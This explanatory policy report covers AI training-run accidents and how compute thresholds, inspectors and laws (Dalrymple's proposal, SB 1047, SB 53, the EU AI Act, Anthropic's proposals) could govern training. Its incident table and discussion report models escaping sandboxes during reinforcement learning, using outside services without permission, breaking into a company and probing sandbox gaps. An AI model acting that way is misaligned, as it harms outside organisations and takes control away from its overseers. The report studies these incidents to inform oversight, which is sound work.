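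| Anthropic's disclosed breaches | Evaluation | Advanced Anthropic models | Access to real organisations | Anthropic disclosed them |
| UK AI Security Institute test, 2026 | Evaluation | GPT-5.6 Sol, with tools | Unsanctioned use of outside services | Institute identified the actions; setup removed after the test |
| Long-running model, OpenAI, 2026 | Internal use | Model for long tasks, with tools | Unwanted actions | Seen in limited use; access paused |
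| Federal websites, summer 2026 | Not stated | OpenAI agents with web access | Public material reposted; no known loss of private data | OpenAI reviewed the cases and warned the agencies |
| Escape of 20 September 2026 | Training (RL) | Unreleased research model, offline search and code | Questions to a public chatbot | Alert within 15 minutes; run stopped by hand, then 11-day pause |

### Which routes to harm have occurred

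RL with tools has led to trouble at two developers, and it did so again at OpenAI after the company had rebuilt its defences. Developers have also made errors in the training setup. The 2019 bug was purely an error of this kind, but the impossible tasks of May 2026 were also developer mistakes, and they prompted agents to look for ways out. The Hugging Face attack happened at the next stage, when staff used a model in a test after training had reinforced bad habits.

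It is less clear that a dangerous ability has ever caused harm by appearing between two checks. The case of the long-running model comes closest, since the tests had missed its failures, but those failures involved behaviour rather than a new ability. None of the cases involves the theft of an unfinished model's weights.

No developer has reported an accident from pretraining alone. Companies have now pretrained many very large models, so this is some evidence that pretraining is safe. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that can't act has few ways to cause an incident that anyone would notice.

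### Compute or tools?

Training compute is a poor way to separate the runs that went wrong from the rest. By the formula C = 6ND, a model with GPT-2's 774 million parameters would have to train on more than 2,000 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. ROME, which uses about 3 billion parameters on each token, would need more than 500 trillion. For comparison, Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 15 trillion. Even with a generous allowance for RL, the GPT-2 and ROME runs must have been far below the threshold. OpenAI has not published the compute of its research models, but it describes the main one behind the July attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the threshold would very probably have covered it.

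Tool access predicts these incidents better than compute does. In every case where a model reached something outside its environment during training, it could run code. This is partly true by definition, since a model without tools can't reach anything. But the developers did not intend to give these models the access they obtained. A rule covering only runs with approved internet access would therefore have missed the September escape, while a rule covering all runs in which a model executes code would have included it.

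Such a rule would also cover many runs in which nothing happened. Nobody has published how many RL runs with tools ended without incident, so there is no way to calculate an accident rate or how much it rises with compute.

Scale may still matter for how bad an accident gets. ROME wasted its owner's processors, while OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in other people's software and broke into a company. This fits the idea that whether a model can get out depends on its tools, while what it does next depends on its ability. But these are only two cases, and OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for its test.

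### Who reports these events

Nearly all of this information comes from the developers. The Hugging Face attack has had more outside scrutiny than the other incidents because METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, independently investigated the models' behaviour. Hugging Face, the victim, also disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents.

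Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective also found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It is to cover training as well as evaluation and deployment (Fortune, 2026), but it will be voluntary.

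In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of its agents' failures. Altman has promised as much transparency as possible, except about weaknesses that OpenAI's agents find in other companies' systems, which he would leave to those companies to disclose (quoted in NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*). The exception is reasonable on security grounds, but it would also cover some of the most serious incidents.

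An accident that stays inside a developer's network leaves no wiki posts and no outside victim to report it, so the public record probably misses more training accidents than break-ins elsewhere. Most of the incidents in the table are OpenAI's, but OpenAI has also published far more than its competitors about what went wrong, so we can't conclude from the table that its training is more dangerous than theirs.

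## What did the 2023 two-threshold proposal require?

On 22 July 2023, David Dalrymple posted a set of rules for large training runs on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on keeping AI systems under human control. *Compute Thresholds* (Dalrymple, 2023) is about a page long, and almost all of it is numbered clauses, with very little argument for them. According to its subtitle, the rules are meant to reduce the risk of a "lab leak" accident during training. Dalrymple writes online as davidad, and his forum profile lists him as a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government research funder. His proposal predates every incident described above except the reversed reward of 2019.

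### The two thresholds

Dalrymple measures a run by the size of its compute graph, which is the full set of operations in a computation and the links that carry the result of one operation into the next. Inspectors must oversee any run above a lower limit, the Frontier threshold, while it is under way. Runs above a higher limit, the Horizon threshold, are forbidden by default. A developer can start a run between the two thresholds without prior approval, but the inspectors are present from the start and can stop it.

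Dalrymple acknowledges that people can still misuse models below the Frontier threshold, but says testing those models can wait until training is over. Both thresholds would rise slightly every day on a published schedule and fall when a discovery makes training more efficient.

The clauses apply to "executing" a compute graph, which includes more than training a model. Taken literally, they would cover any use of a finished model, because the model's parameters are an input and the counting rule includes the compute used to produce them. Answering a single question with a model above the Horizon threshold would then require an international vote. Dalrymple presumably didn't intend this, since the title limits the rules to training runs. But the wording matters for evaluations like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, which the rules would cover only if they applied to every execution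 and not just to training.

### Inspectors with the power to pause

The inspectors would work for a government or an international body and specialise in frontier training runs. Dalrymple rules out anyone with a past or present conflict of interest with the developer under inspection, and he would like inspectors to have experience of frontier AI. It may be hard to find many people who meet both conditions, because most people with that experience got it at a handful of companies. A former Google engineer could inspect OpenAI, since the rule covers only conflicts with the developer being inspected, but she might still own shares in a competitor.

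The inspectors' work includes dangerous-capability evaluations at several points in the run, and the developer must set aside a fixed share of the run's compute for this work. Dalrymple does not name a share. If it were 1 percent, the inspectors would have 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP in the earlier example of a 400-billion-parameter model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Generating one token with this model takes about 8 × 10^11 FLOP, so they could generate 4.5 × 10^11 tokens, or 45 million test attempts of 10,000 tokens each. Even a small share would allow a lot of testing, and the inspectors would probably run short of time and skilled staff before they ran short of compute.

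Dalrymple would let inspectors pause a run whenever they find signs that the model is getting too dangerous for the precautions around it. The same level of hacking skill might justify a pause if the sandbox is connected to the internet, but not if the machines have no outside connection. A developer should therefore be able to end a pause by improving containment instead of abandoning the model. The developer can also appeal for permission to continue. Dalrymple asks for due process but doesn't specify who would hear the appeal, set a deadline or say who has to prove what. Since the developer is asking to continue, the run presumably stays paused during the appeal, so any delay harms the developer.

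The incidents of 2026 support this power to pause better than any other part of the proposal. An inspector with no stake in the schedule might have stopped OpenAI's runs in late May, when staff noticed the forbidden internet access, if the inspector had been watching network traffic as well as test scores. A rule giving one person the authority to decide would also have helped in September, when staff hesitated over whether to stop the run.

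Inspectors would judge the precautions against a body of standards, most of which, Dalrymple says, had yet to be written. Some would cover cybersecurity, including protection of the weights. Others would cover formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program meets a specification, for instance that a sandbox never passes a message to an outside address. He also mentions determinism, meaning that the same computation on the same inputs gives exactly the same result. If a training run is deterministic, an inspector can repeat part of it to confirm that the developer ran what it declared. Large runs often aren't deterministic, because thousands of chips add up numbers in a varying order and the rounding errors differ. Until the standards are written, a decision to pause rests on the inspector's own judgement, which a developer would challenge on appeal.

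### Exceptions above the Horizon threshold

A run above the Horizon threshold needs two approvals. A supermajority of an international board of experts has to find the case for the run's safety mechanisms convincing, and the representatives of all the parties to the rules have to agree. Dalrymple does not say how large the supermajority must be or who would appoint the board.

Unanimity would be hard to achieve. If 20 parties each had a 95 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, all 20 would agree only 36 percent of the time. Governments watch each other, so their votes would not be independent, but a government whose companies had fallen behind would have an obvious motive to refuse. The best reason for unanimity is that the kind of accident Dalrymple has in mind might cross borders, so every country exposed to it has a claim to a say in the decision. In practice, the Horizon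 threshold would come close to banning any run above it until the daily increases caught up.

### Counting a run's whole history

The most unusual part of the proposal is the way it counts compute. Dalrymple would charge a run with all the computation in its causal history back to September 2021. If the run is a fine-tune (further training of an existing model), the base model's training counts. So does the training of any model that may have generated some of the data. He applies the rule recursively, which brings in the ancestors of those models as well. As a formula, the total T is

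T = Σ wᵢ nᵢ

The sum covers every computation i since September 2021 that contributed to the run, including the run itself. Here nᵢ is the number of operations in computation i, and wᵢ is a weight for its number format.

One computation often contributes to a model by several paths, a case Dalrymple doesn't discuss. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on a pretrained model, V3-Base, using some data made for the chat model DeepSeek-V3. According to *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's models, R1's first examples of reasoning came from R1-Zero, which also starts from V3-Base. The chat model learned partly from data generated by models derived from internal variants of R1. An inspector who simply added up the totals of R1's parents would count V3-Base at least three times: directly, through V3 and through R1-Zero. Dalrymple's phrase,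 "all computations in the causal history", fits better with counting each computation once, and the formula above follows that reading. Counting this way requires a list of individual computations, because a single total for each parent would not reveal the overlap.

Under what Dalrymple calls a safe harbour, a developer need not trace any inputs if every starting value in the compute graph is either random noise or data that provably existed before September 2021, joined together in random order. Noise carries nothing over from an earlier model, and data from before that date can't contain the output of a later one. Dalrymple gives no reason for the date, but most of GPT-4's training data ended that month, and text from before then contains little machine writing.

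The order has to be random because a capable model could arrange the texts so that their order carries information from its training. But a model's choice of texts can carry such information too, and the safe harbour does not restrict that choice. A developer could use a strong recent model to pick the best tenth of an archive from 2020 and still count none of that model's training. The wording is also too strict in one respect, because developers normally start some of a language model's parameters at exactly one or zero. Read literally, it would deny the safe harbour to almost every existing design. A redraft could easily fix that. The safe harbour would also seldom help with the RL runs in which most of the recorded accidents happened, because their tasks, tools and scoring models are mostly new.

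### Standard FLOPs

The weights wᵢ convert operations into what Dalrymple calls standard FLOPs. Computers store numbers in formats of different lengths, and chips handle shorter numbers faster but with less precision. One multiplication counts as 0.7 in NF4 (a 4-bit format), 1 in FP8 (an 8-bit format), and 1.2, 1.3 and 1.33 in the 16-, 32- and 64-bit formats. A developer who moves from 16 bits to 8 could therefore perform 20 percent more operations before reaching a fixed threshold.

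Dalrymple offers these figures as examples and would prefer to base them on experiments, such as comparing the perplexity of training runs that differ only in number format. If a model needed 1.2 times as many operations in FP8 as in FP16 to reach the same perplexity, the 16-bit weight of 1.2 would be right. The list covers only multiplications. About half of the operations in C = 6ND are additions, and chips often multiply in a short format and add in a longer one. Anyone applying the rule would have to decide how to count the additions, or developers could argue for halving their totals.

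### A worked example

Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP in FP8 to fine-tune an intermediate model, which someone else made by training a large base model a little further. The fine-tuning data are synthetic, generated by another model called the teacher. All of this happened after September 2021, and every operation, including additions, is weighted by its number format.

| Computation | Operations (FLOP) | Format and weight | Standard FLOPs |
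|---|---|---|---|
| The fine-tune itself | 2 × 10^24 | FP8, 1.0 | 0.2 × 10^25 |
| Training the base model | 3 × 10^25 | FP16, 1.2 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Training the intermediate model | 10^24 | FP8, 1.0 | 0.1 × 10^25 |
| Training the teacher | 4 × 10^25 | FP8, 1.0 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| Generating the synthetic data | 10^24 | FP8, 1.0 | 0.1 × 10^25 |
| Total | 7.4 × 10^25 | | 8.0 × 10^25 |

The total is 40 times the run's own compute. Almost all of the increase comes from the base model and the teacher, while the format weights raise the total by only 8 percent. A developer near a threshold would gain much more by disputing which earlier models its run drew on than by changing the number format.

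The teacher's compute is also the hardest entry to fill in. If the developer bought the data from a company that keeps its compute secret, the developer can only guess. If the guess is off by a factor of 2.2, the average error when Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores, the total could be anywhere between 5.8 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26.

### What the rule closes off

Without recursive counting, a developer could stay under a threshold by building a large model in small steps. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, for example, the developer could train a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, start a second run of the same size from the finished parameters, and then do the same for a third. Each run would be well below the threshold, but the final model would have taken 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in total. Under Dalrymple's rule, the third run would cross the threshold partway through, and the inspectors would have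 to be present.

Recursive counting adds all of a model's pretraining compute to the total for each later run, so it also covers short RL runs with tools that a rule based on the current run alone could miss. A large model therefore stays under oversight through every later stage of training, however small. This answers much of the objection that compute thresholds apply to the harmless part of training, although inspectors would still have to monitor the pretraining.

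A developer might also use most of its compute to train a teacher model, then train a smaller student model to imitate it, a method called distillation. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) calls leaving the teacher's training out of the count the "distillation loophole". Its example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the cost of training R1, one of its teachers.

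Researchers often leave the teacher out in their own calculations. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) has an optional term for the teacher's pretraining and sets it to zero where the teacher already exists. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), in which small models work out which person or thing a name refers to, uses

C = 6NₛD + 2NₜD + 2NₛD_gen

Here Nₛ and Nₜ are the sizes of the student and the teacher, D is the number of tokens the student trains on, and D_gen is the number of tokens it generates. The middle term is the compute the teacher uses to score the student's training text. The formula leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. That is sensible for measuring the compute used in an experiment, but a safety rule based on this formula would let a developer leave most of its compute uncounted by using it to train the teacher.

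But Dalrymple's rule counts all of the teacher's training compute toward the student's total, however little the student learned from it. If a research group distilled a large model into a tiny one that could only match names to people, the tiny model's total would include all of the large model's compute, and the group might face inspection or a ban. He sets no minimum amount of teacher data below which the teacher's compute would not count.

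### Text written by other models

The rule is harder to apply to data from the web. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data, but it noticed that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3-Base may therefore have learned from those models indirectly. Dalrymple counts any model that "may have been used" to generate some of the data, so V3-Base's total would include the compute used to train whichever OpenAI models wrote the answers, and DeepSeek has no way to find out which ones did.

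Web text from 2026 must contain far more text written by models, and from many more models. Suppose that training all the models whose writing has reached the web took a hypothetical 3 × 10^27 FLOP. A student project that uses 10^22 FLOP to train on recent web pages would then have a total of 3.0 × 10^27, and a frontier run that uses 10^26 would have 3.1 × 10^27. The frontier run is 10,000 times larger, but the totals differ by about 3 percent. Any threshold low enough to cover the frontier run would almost certainly cover the student project too.

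The safe harbour would exempt the student project only if it used no data from the past five years. That might be acceptable for testing a new training method, but a developer who wants to sell the model would find it hard to accept, because the model would lack information about recent events and current software.

The European Union faced the same problem because its AI Act refers to the cumulative compute used to train a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count the compute used to train a base model whose parameters a developer reuses. They also count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer discards. They exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since a developer may be unable to distinguish it from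 other public data. They also exclude the compute used to train a teacher model. Casper and colleagues had praised an earlier draft for counting teacher models, so the Commission seems to have changed its mind before the final version.

The run in the worked example comes to 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP under the Commission's rules if the synthetic data are private. The Commission counts all number formats equally and accepts estimates within 30 percent, so the difference between FP8 and FP16 in Dalrymple's scheme would fall within its margin of error.

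Casper and colleagues would count a private teacher but leave out resources that others have released openly, because records of where open models and data came from are often inconsistent and anyone can start from them for free. To stop a developer from publishing its own half-finished model and then leaving it out of the count, they suggest that regulators still count whatever the developer released in roughly the previous six months. In the example, if companies keep the base model, the intermediate model and the teacher private, this method gives a total of 7.4 × 10^25. If others released all three openly, the total falls to 3 × 10^24, which covers only the fine-tune and the generation of the data.

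Exempting open models makes sense for regulating companies by how much they spend, but it makes little sense for preventing accidents, because a model that can get out of a sandbox is just as dangerous if its parameters were downloaded for free. A rule aimed at accidents should count every base model, as the Commission does, and every teacher model that a developer deliberately uses above some minimum, but ignore model output that happens to be in public text. In the worked example, this gives the same total as Dalrymple's method, and it would still prevent developers from avoiding the threshold by training in small steps. The rule would miss some teaching, since a developer could publish its synthetic data and then collect it again as public text, but the count would again distinguish large runs from small ones.

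Even this narrower rule needs good records. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how R1 reasons, finds that several stages of R1's training relied heavily on data from earlier stages and that few details of those data are public. An outsider could not calculate R1's total training compute, even though its parameters are free to download and its makers have published a paper on its training. A developer could presumably calculate the total for its own models if it started keeping records early enough.

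### What the proposal leaves out

Dalrymple gives no value for either threshold, which makes the proposal difficult to judge because it could affect a few companies or thousands. He also leaves four matters to later work: licences for developers, users and inspectors; the registration of plans for training and deployment; the tracking of high-performance chips such as Nvidia's H100; and the verification of a run's size. He notes that verification matters most for runs just below the Frontier threshold and suggests cryptographic proofs, which could in principle confirm a run's compute total without revealing the model. But a proof that a computer performed certain operations does not establish where the data came from. The recursive count depends on the data's origin, so it is harder to verify than a count of the run alone.

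*Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* (2023), published by the London AI company Conjecture the day before Dalrymple's post, also recommends two thresholds called Frontier and Horizon. The version on LessWrong links to Dalrymple's post for the details, so he and Conjecture had probably been in contact. Conjecture's proposal fills one gap in his by having companies register runs above a certain size in advance, so that inspectors would know where to go. It calls for closer monitoring, strict reporting and regular audits above the lower threshold, and a ban above the upper one that the government might relax if developers had credible plans for controlling their models. It counts only the compute of the model's own training run and doesn't mention earlier models it was built from or number formats. This is simpler to administer, but developers could still avoid the thresholds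 by building a model through a series of smaller runs. Conjecture doesn't give figures for the thresholds either.

Few people discussed Dalrymple's proposal in public. The AI Alignment Forum's *Compute Governance* page lists it with 26 points and two comments. One comment is a question about what it means to aggregate inputs recursively, and the other explains it with a chain of three models. The posts that link to the proposal are Conjecture's recommendations, a list of safety problems by Dalrymple himself, and a broad review of research agendas posted on two forums. Two comments elsewhere also mention it in passing. Nobody in the comments raised the problem of model-written web text or asked for the missing numbers.

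## Which laws and other proposals regulate training itself?

No government has assigned inspectors to training runs or banned runs above a certain size, both of which Dalrymple proposed in 2023. Most laws that mention training compute use it to decide which developers must publish safety plans, test their models or report accidents, without regulating the run itself. The three partial exceptions are a US order that required notice of planned runs, a California bill that the governor vetoed, and European rules under which some duties can begin before pretraining does. Several proposals go much further, including a recent one from the head of a leading AI company.

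### Notice of planned runs

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Companies developing or intending to develop such a model had to tell the federal government about their current and planned training, their protection of the training process and the weights, and the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed collecting this information every quarter, with each report covering plans for the next six months, but never finalized the rule.

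The order gave no official the power to refuse or halt a training run. Under it, the government would have learned where the large runs were, which inspectors would need to know, but the order did not create any inspectors. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct. Grok-3, the first model known to exceed the order's threshold, came out in February 2025, so xAI presumably did much of the training while the order still applied.

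Some researchers expected notification requirements to become stricter. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested that regulators should next require a risk assessment before each frontier run. The developer would submit a safety case with evidence about the model's expected abilities, its information security and its plans for testing, and outside assessors would comment on it. Later, regulators might also have to approve each run, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. They would block the run unless they were satisfied that the risks were low enough. Companies that refused to take part would lose access to large numbers of advanced chips.

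Belfield argues that this would add little work, because developers already plan and check such expensive runs carefully. That is plausible for the paperwork, but a regulator who can refuse a run will usually need some time to decide, and the delay could matter because American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. US policy moved the other way within months of his paper.

### California's vetoed bill

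SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, came closer than any other American bill to regulating training itself. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, as well as versions of those models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

Before training began, the bill would have required developers to protect the model against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol, make senior staff responsible for it, and build a way to promptly shut down training and all copies of the model under their control. Developers would have had to specify in the protocol when they would use the shutdown. Before releasing the model, or using it even internally for anything beyond training and testing, they would have had to assess whether it could cause mass casualties or comparably severe harm, and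 take reasonable care to prevent this. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

The attorney general could have sued a developer that broke these rules and sought a court order against it, but wouldn't have had to approve runs in advance. In an emergency, the developer would have decided whether to stop. But the shutdown duty addresses a real weakness. In OpenAI's September escape, the automatic stop failed and staff hesitated to end the run by hand. A working switch would have solved the first problem, and a protocol for when to use it might have solved the second.

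Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The record of training accidents partly supports him, since the GPT-2 and ROME runs were far below 10^26 operations. But those two runs did little damage, and the bill was aimed at catastrophes. If the concern is accidents in training, a better criticism is that the bill applied the same duties to the whole run and included nothing specific about the moment when a model first receives tools.

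### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole European market, once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The developer can try to rebut this presumption. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will.

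The second condition makes the deadline much earlier. A developer who knows three weeks before final pretraining that a model will pass the threshold, the longest lead that Erben and colleagues suggest, has to notify the Commission at least a week before training starts. One who knows only a week ahead has until a week after the start. The 65-day run described earlier, which uses 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in total, passes 10^25 on about day 18. If the notice period began only then, the notice would be due on about day 32, halfway through the run.

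Developers can continue training whatever the Commission thinks of the notice. The Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the machines it runs on. The Act is less clear about when these duties start. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but under its preamble, developers should manage systemic risk throughout a model's life. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats the large pretraining run as the start of that life.

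The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets more definite rules for companies that sign it. They agree to run lighter tests at set points during development and a full risk assessment before release. They may define the test points by time, training compute, stage of development or the tools the model can use. They also agree to protect unreleased weights and to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This last commitment is in principle a duty to stop a dangerous run, but the developer sets the criteria and makes the judgement, within limits that the Commission can question later.

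Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the AI Act, but must show in some other way that it complies.

The Commission's rules for counting compute include RL, so a developer can't stay under the Act's threshold by moving work from pretraining to RL. But a company that trains someone else's model further normally takes on a developer's duties only if its own training uses more than a third of the original compute. If the original model took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the company could use up to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on RL with tools, the setting in which most of the recorded accidents happened, without taking on those duties under this rule.

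A more serious gap is that the Act may not cover models that no one intends to sell. It defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. OpenAI did not plan to release the research models that escaped from their sandboxes in May 2026, so it could argue that the Act did not cover them, however large they were. The Commission might answer that such research is part of developing a product that OpenAI does sell. It is hard to say how far the Act applies to purely experimental runs until the Commission or a court decides a case.

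Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's sale, or order its withdrawal. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of these powers expressly allows the Commission to halt a training run, although a demand to reduce a risk might leave a developer with little choice but to stop one.

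### The state laws

After the veto, California passed a milder law, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. The threshold is again 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and RL, and most of the duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law covers a developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold, but the developer doesn't have to notify the state of the run or get permission for it.

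Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the decision to use a model extensively inside the company. Developers must also publish a report on each new model when they release it, and send the state regular summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use.

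Under SB 53, the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so a promise to pause training under certain conditions could become enforceable. This gives developers a reason to promise less. Anthropic wrote a separate document for SB 53 and kept its own scaling policy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz takes this as evidence that a company will write one document to satisfy the law and another that it actually intends to follow. The fine is also small compared with the cost of a frontier run.

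SB 53's incident rules would miss most of what went wrong in 2026. The law requires a report within 15 days if a model causes death or injury through loss of control, if a catastrophic risk materialises, or if stolen or altered weights lead to death or injury. None of the known training accidents injured anyone. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents arguably met this condition when they searched for gaps in their sandboxes, but one could equally argue that they were looking for answers and deceived nobody.

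New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators passed a stricter version in June 2025 that would have barred developers from deploying a model that created too great a risk of mass casualties or very large losses. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It still has a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and sets up an office to oversee developers. Neither version gives an official the power to stop a training run.

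Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation. ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, counted three states with laws requiring frontier safety frameworks by August. All three laws are meant mainly to make developers explain what they do. That could help outsiders notice a company that trains models carelessly, but only after the company has written down its plans or reported an accident.

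### Federal policy now depends on cyber ability

The United States has no federal law that applies to training runs based on how much compute they use. Current federal policy instead uses a capability threshold, which it applies shortly before release. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" and crediting the administration with removing constraints on AI developers.

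The order sets up a voluntary scheme in which the government tests how well a model can attack computer systems. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, agencies must develop a classified set of tests and a score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The developer then gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* quotes David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, as saying that officials had agreed to apply the order only to models with a marked jump in cyber ability, such as Anthropic's Mythos, and not to every new version.

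A small model that is very good at hacking could therefore qualify, while a much larger one that is poor at it would not. This addresses one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047. But the scheme doesn't require anyone to test checkpoints, so it would not catch a dangerous ability during a run. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* notes that the order also expressly says it must not be read as authorising mandatory licences or permits to develop a model.

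The government seems to exercise more control in practice than the order suggests. ARI wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases based on unspecified criteria. If that is right, developers face something like a licensing system without published rules. But the reported controls apply to releases, and a company can keep training a model that officials hold back.

*congress moves at tech pace the frontier act* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would reintroduce a compute threshold. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit. Those with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in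 spending, probably about five companies, would need a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously.

The bill's continuous assessment could let outsiders observe training if assessors had access to unfinished models. Its main purpose is still visibility. A different bill, from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. That would affect training, though a developer would need to know beforehand whether a run would produce such a system.

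### How Anthropic's position changed in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic published a framework for federal legislation that applied to developers who trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wanted the government to review these criteria at least once a year. A start-up with little revenue could train a model at 10^26 FLOP and remain exempt if its research budget stayed below $1 billion. It is reasonable to spare small companies the administrative burden, but an accident during that start-up's training would be no less harmful than one at a larger company.

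Developers above the thresholds would have to publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. Anthropic suggested a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to keep companies from choosing a lenient one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also asks developers to secure the whole development environment against outsiders and insiders and to test their defences regularly, which is the duty that applies most directly to training. The government's power to intervene would apply to deployment.

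Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the same month, proposes mandatory outside tests for models above a compute threshold in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. The essay compares this system with the regulation of aircraft, but aviation rules apply well before an aircraft is ready for passengers. In the United States, a manufacturer needs an experimental certificate before it can even fly a prototype, because the prototype could crash on people on the ground. That part of the comparison would support rules for a model's first use of tools during training.

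In June, Amodei thought stricter measures might become necessary if the most powerful systems came to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, but he did not want to get ahead of the evidence. On 30 November, he proposed the power to block training. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. He calls this an early outline, and many details are missing.

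The first principle would require companies to assess risks before training and internal use as well as before release. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that companies would also have to disclose serious incidents caused by their models. Under the second principle, government agencies or government-licensed outside organisations would carry out mandatory tests and audits. If they found an unacceptable risk, regulators could stop a release, internal use or training through a clear procedure.

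The fifth principle would also let regulators block the training or deployment of a model that reached a set level of ability without matching improvements in safety and security. The Spanish-language news site Diario TI reports that Amodei prefers such capability thresholds to caps on compute and would let a qualified agency set them, but does not suggest any values. This power is broader than any in SB 1047 because the agency could act without first suing the developer. But it would be harder to use at the start of a run, when the agency would have only forecasts of the model's ability.

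Embedded evaluators could better inform these decisions. They would have access similar to an employee's, an arrangement Diario TI compares to bank supervision. But Amodei's outline gives the regulator the power to stop a run. The inspectors Dalrymple proposes could pause a run themselves, which would save time if an agent had already escaped.

The speed limit regulates training less directly. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to help build the next frontier models, except for safety work. A regulator could extend the wait. The wait would give people time to find a flaw in the new model before it could spread to later models through training data or code. It would not prevent an accident during the new model's own training, which is over by the time the wait begins.

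Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this wait. Diario TI reports that Amodei admits this is far shorter than the wait he wants the law to require. The company says it will extend the delay to its next pretraining run if its safety work is not good enough by January. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has also begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. A pre-training assessment might demand precautions like these, but Anthropic adopted them voluntarily and can drop them. Diario TI notes that Amodei describes them as experiments, not permanent commitments.

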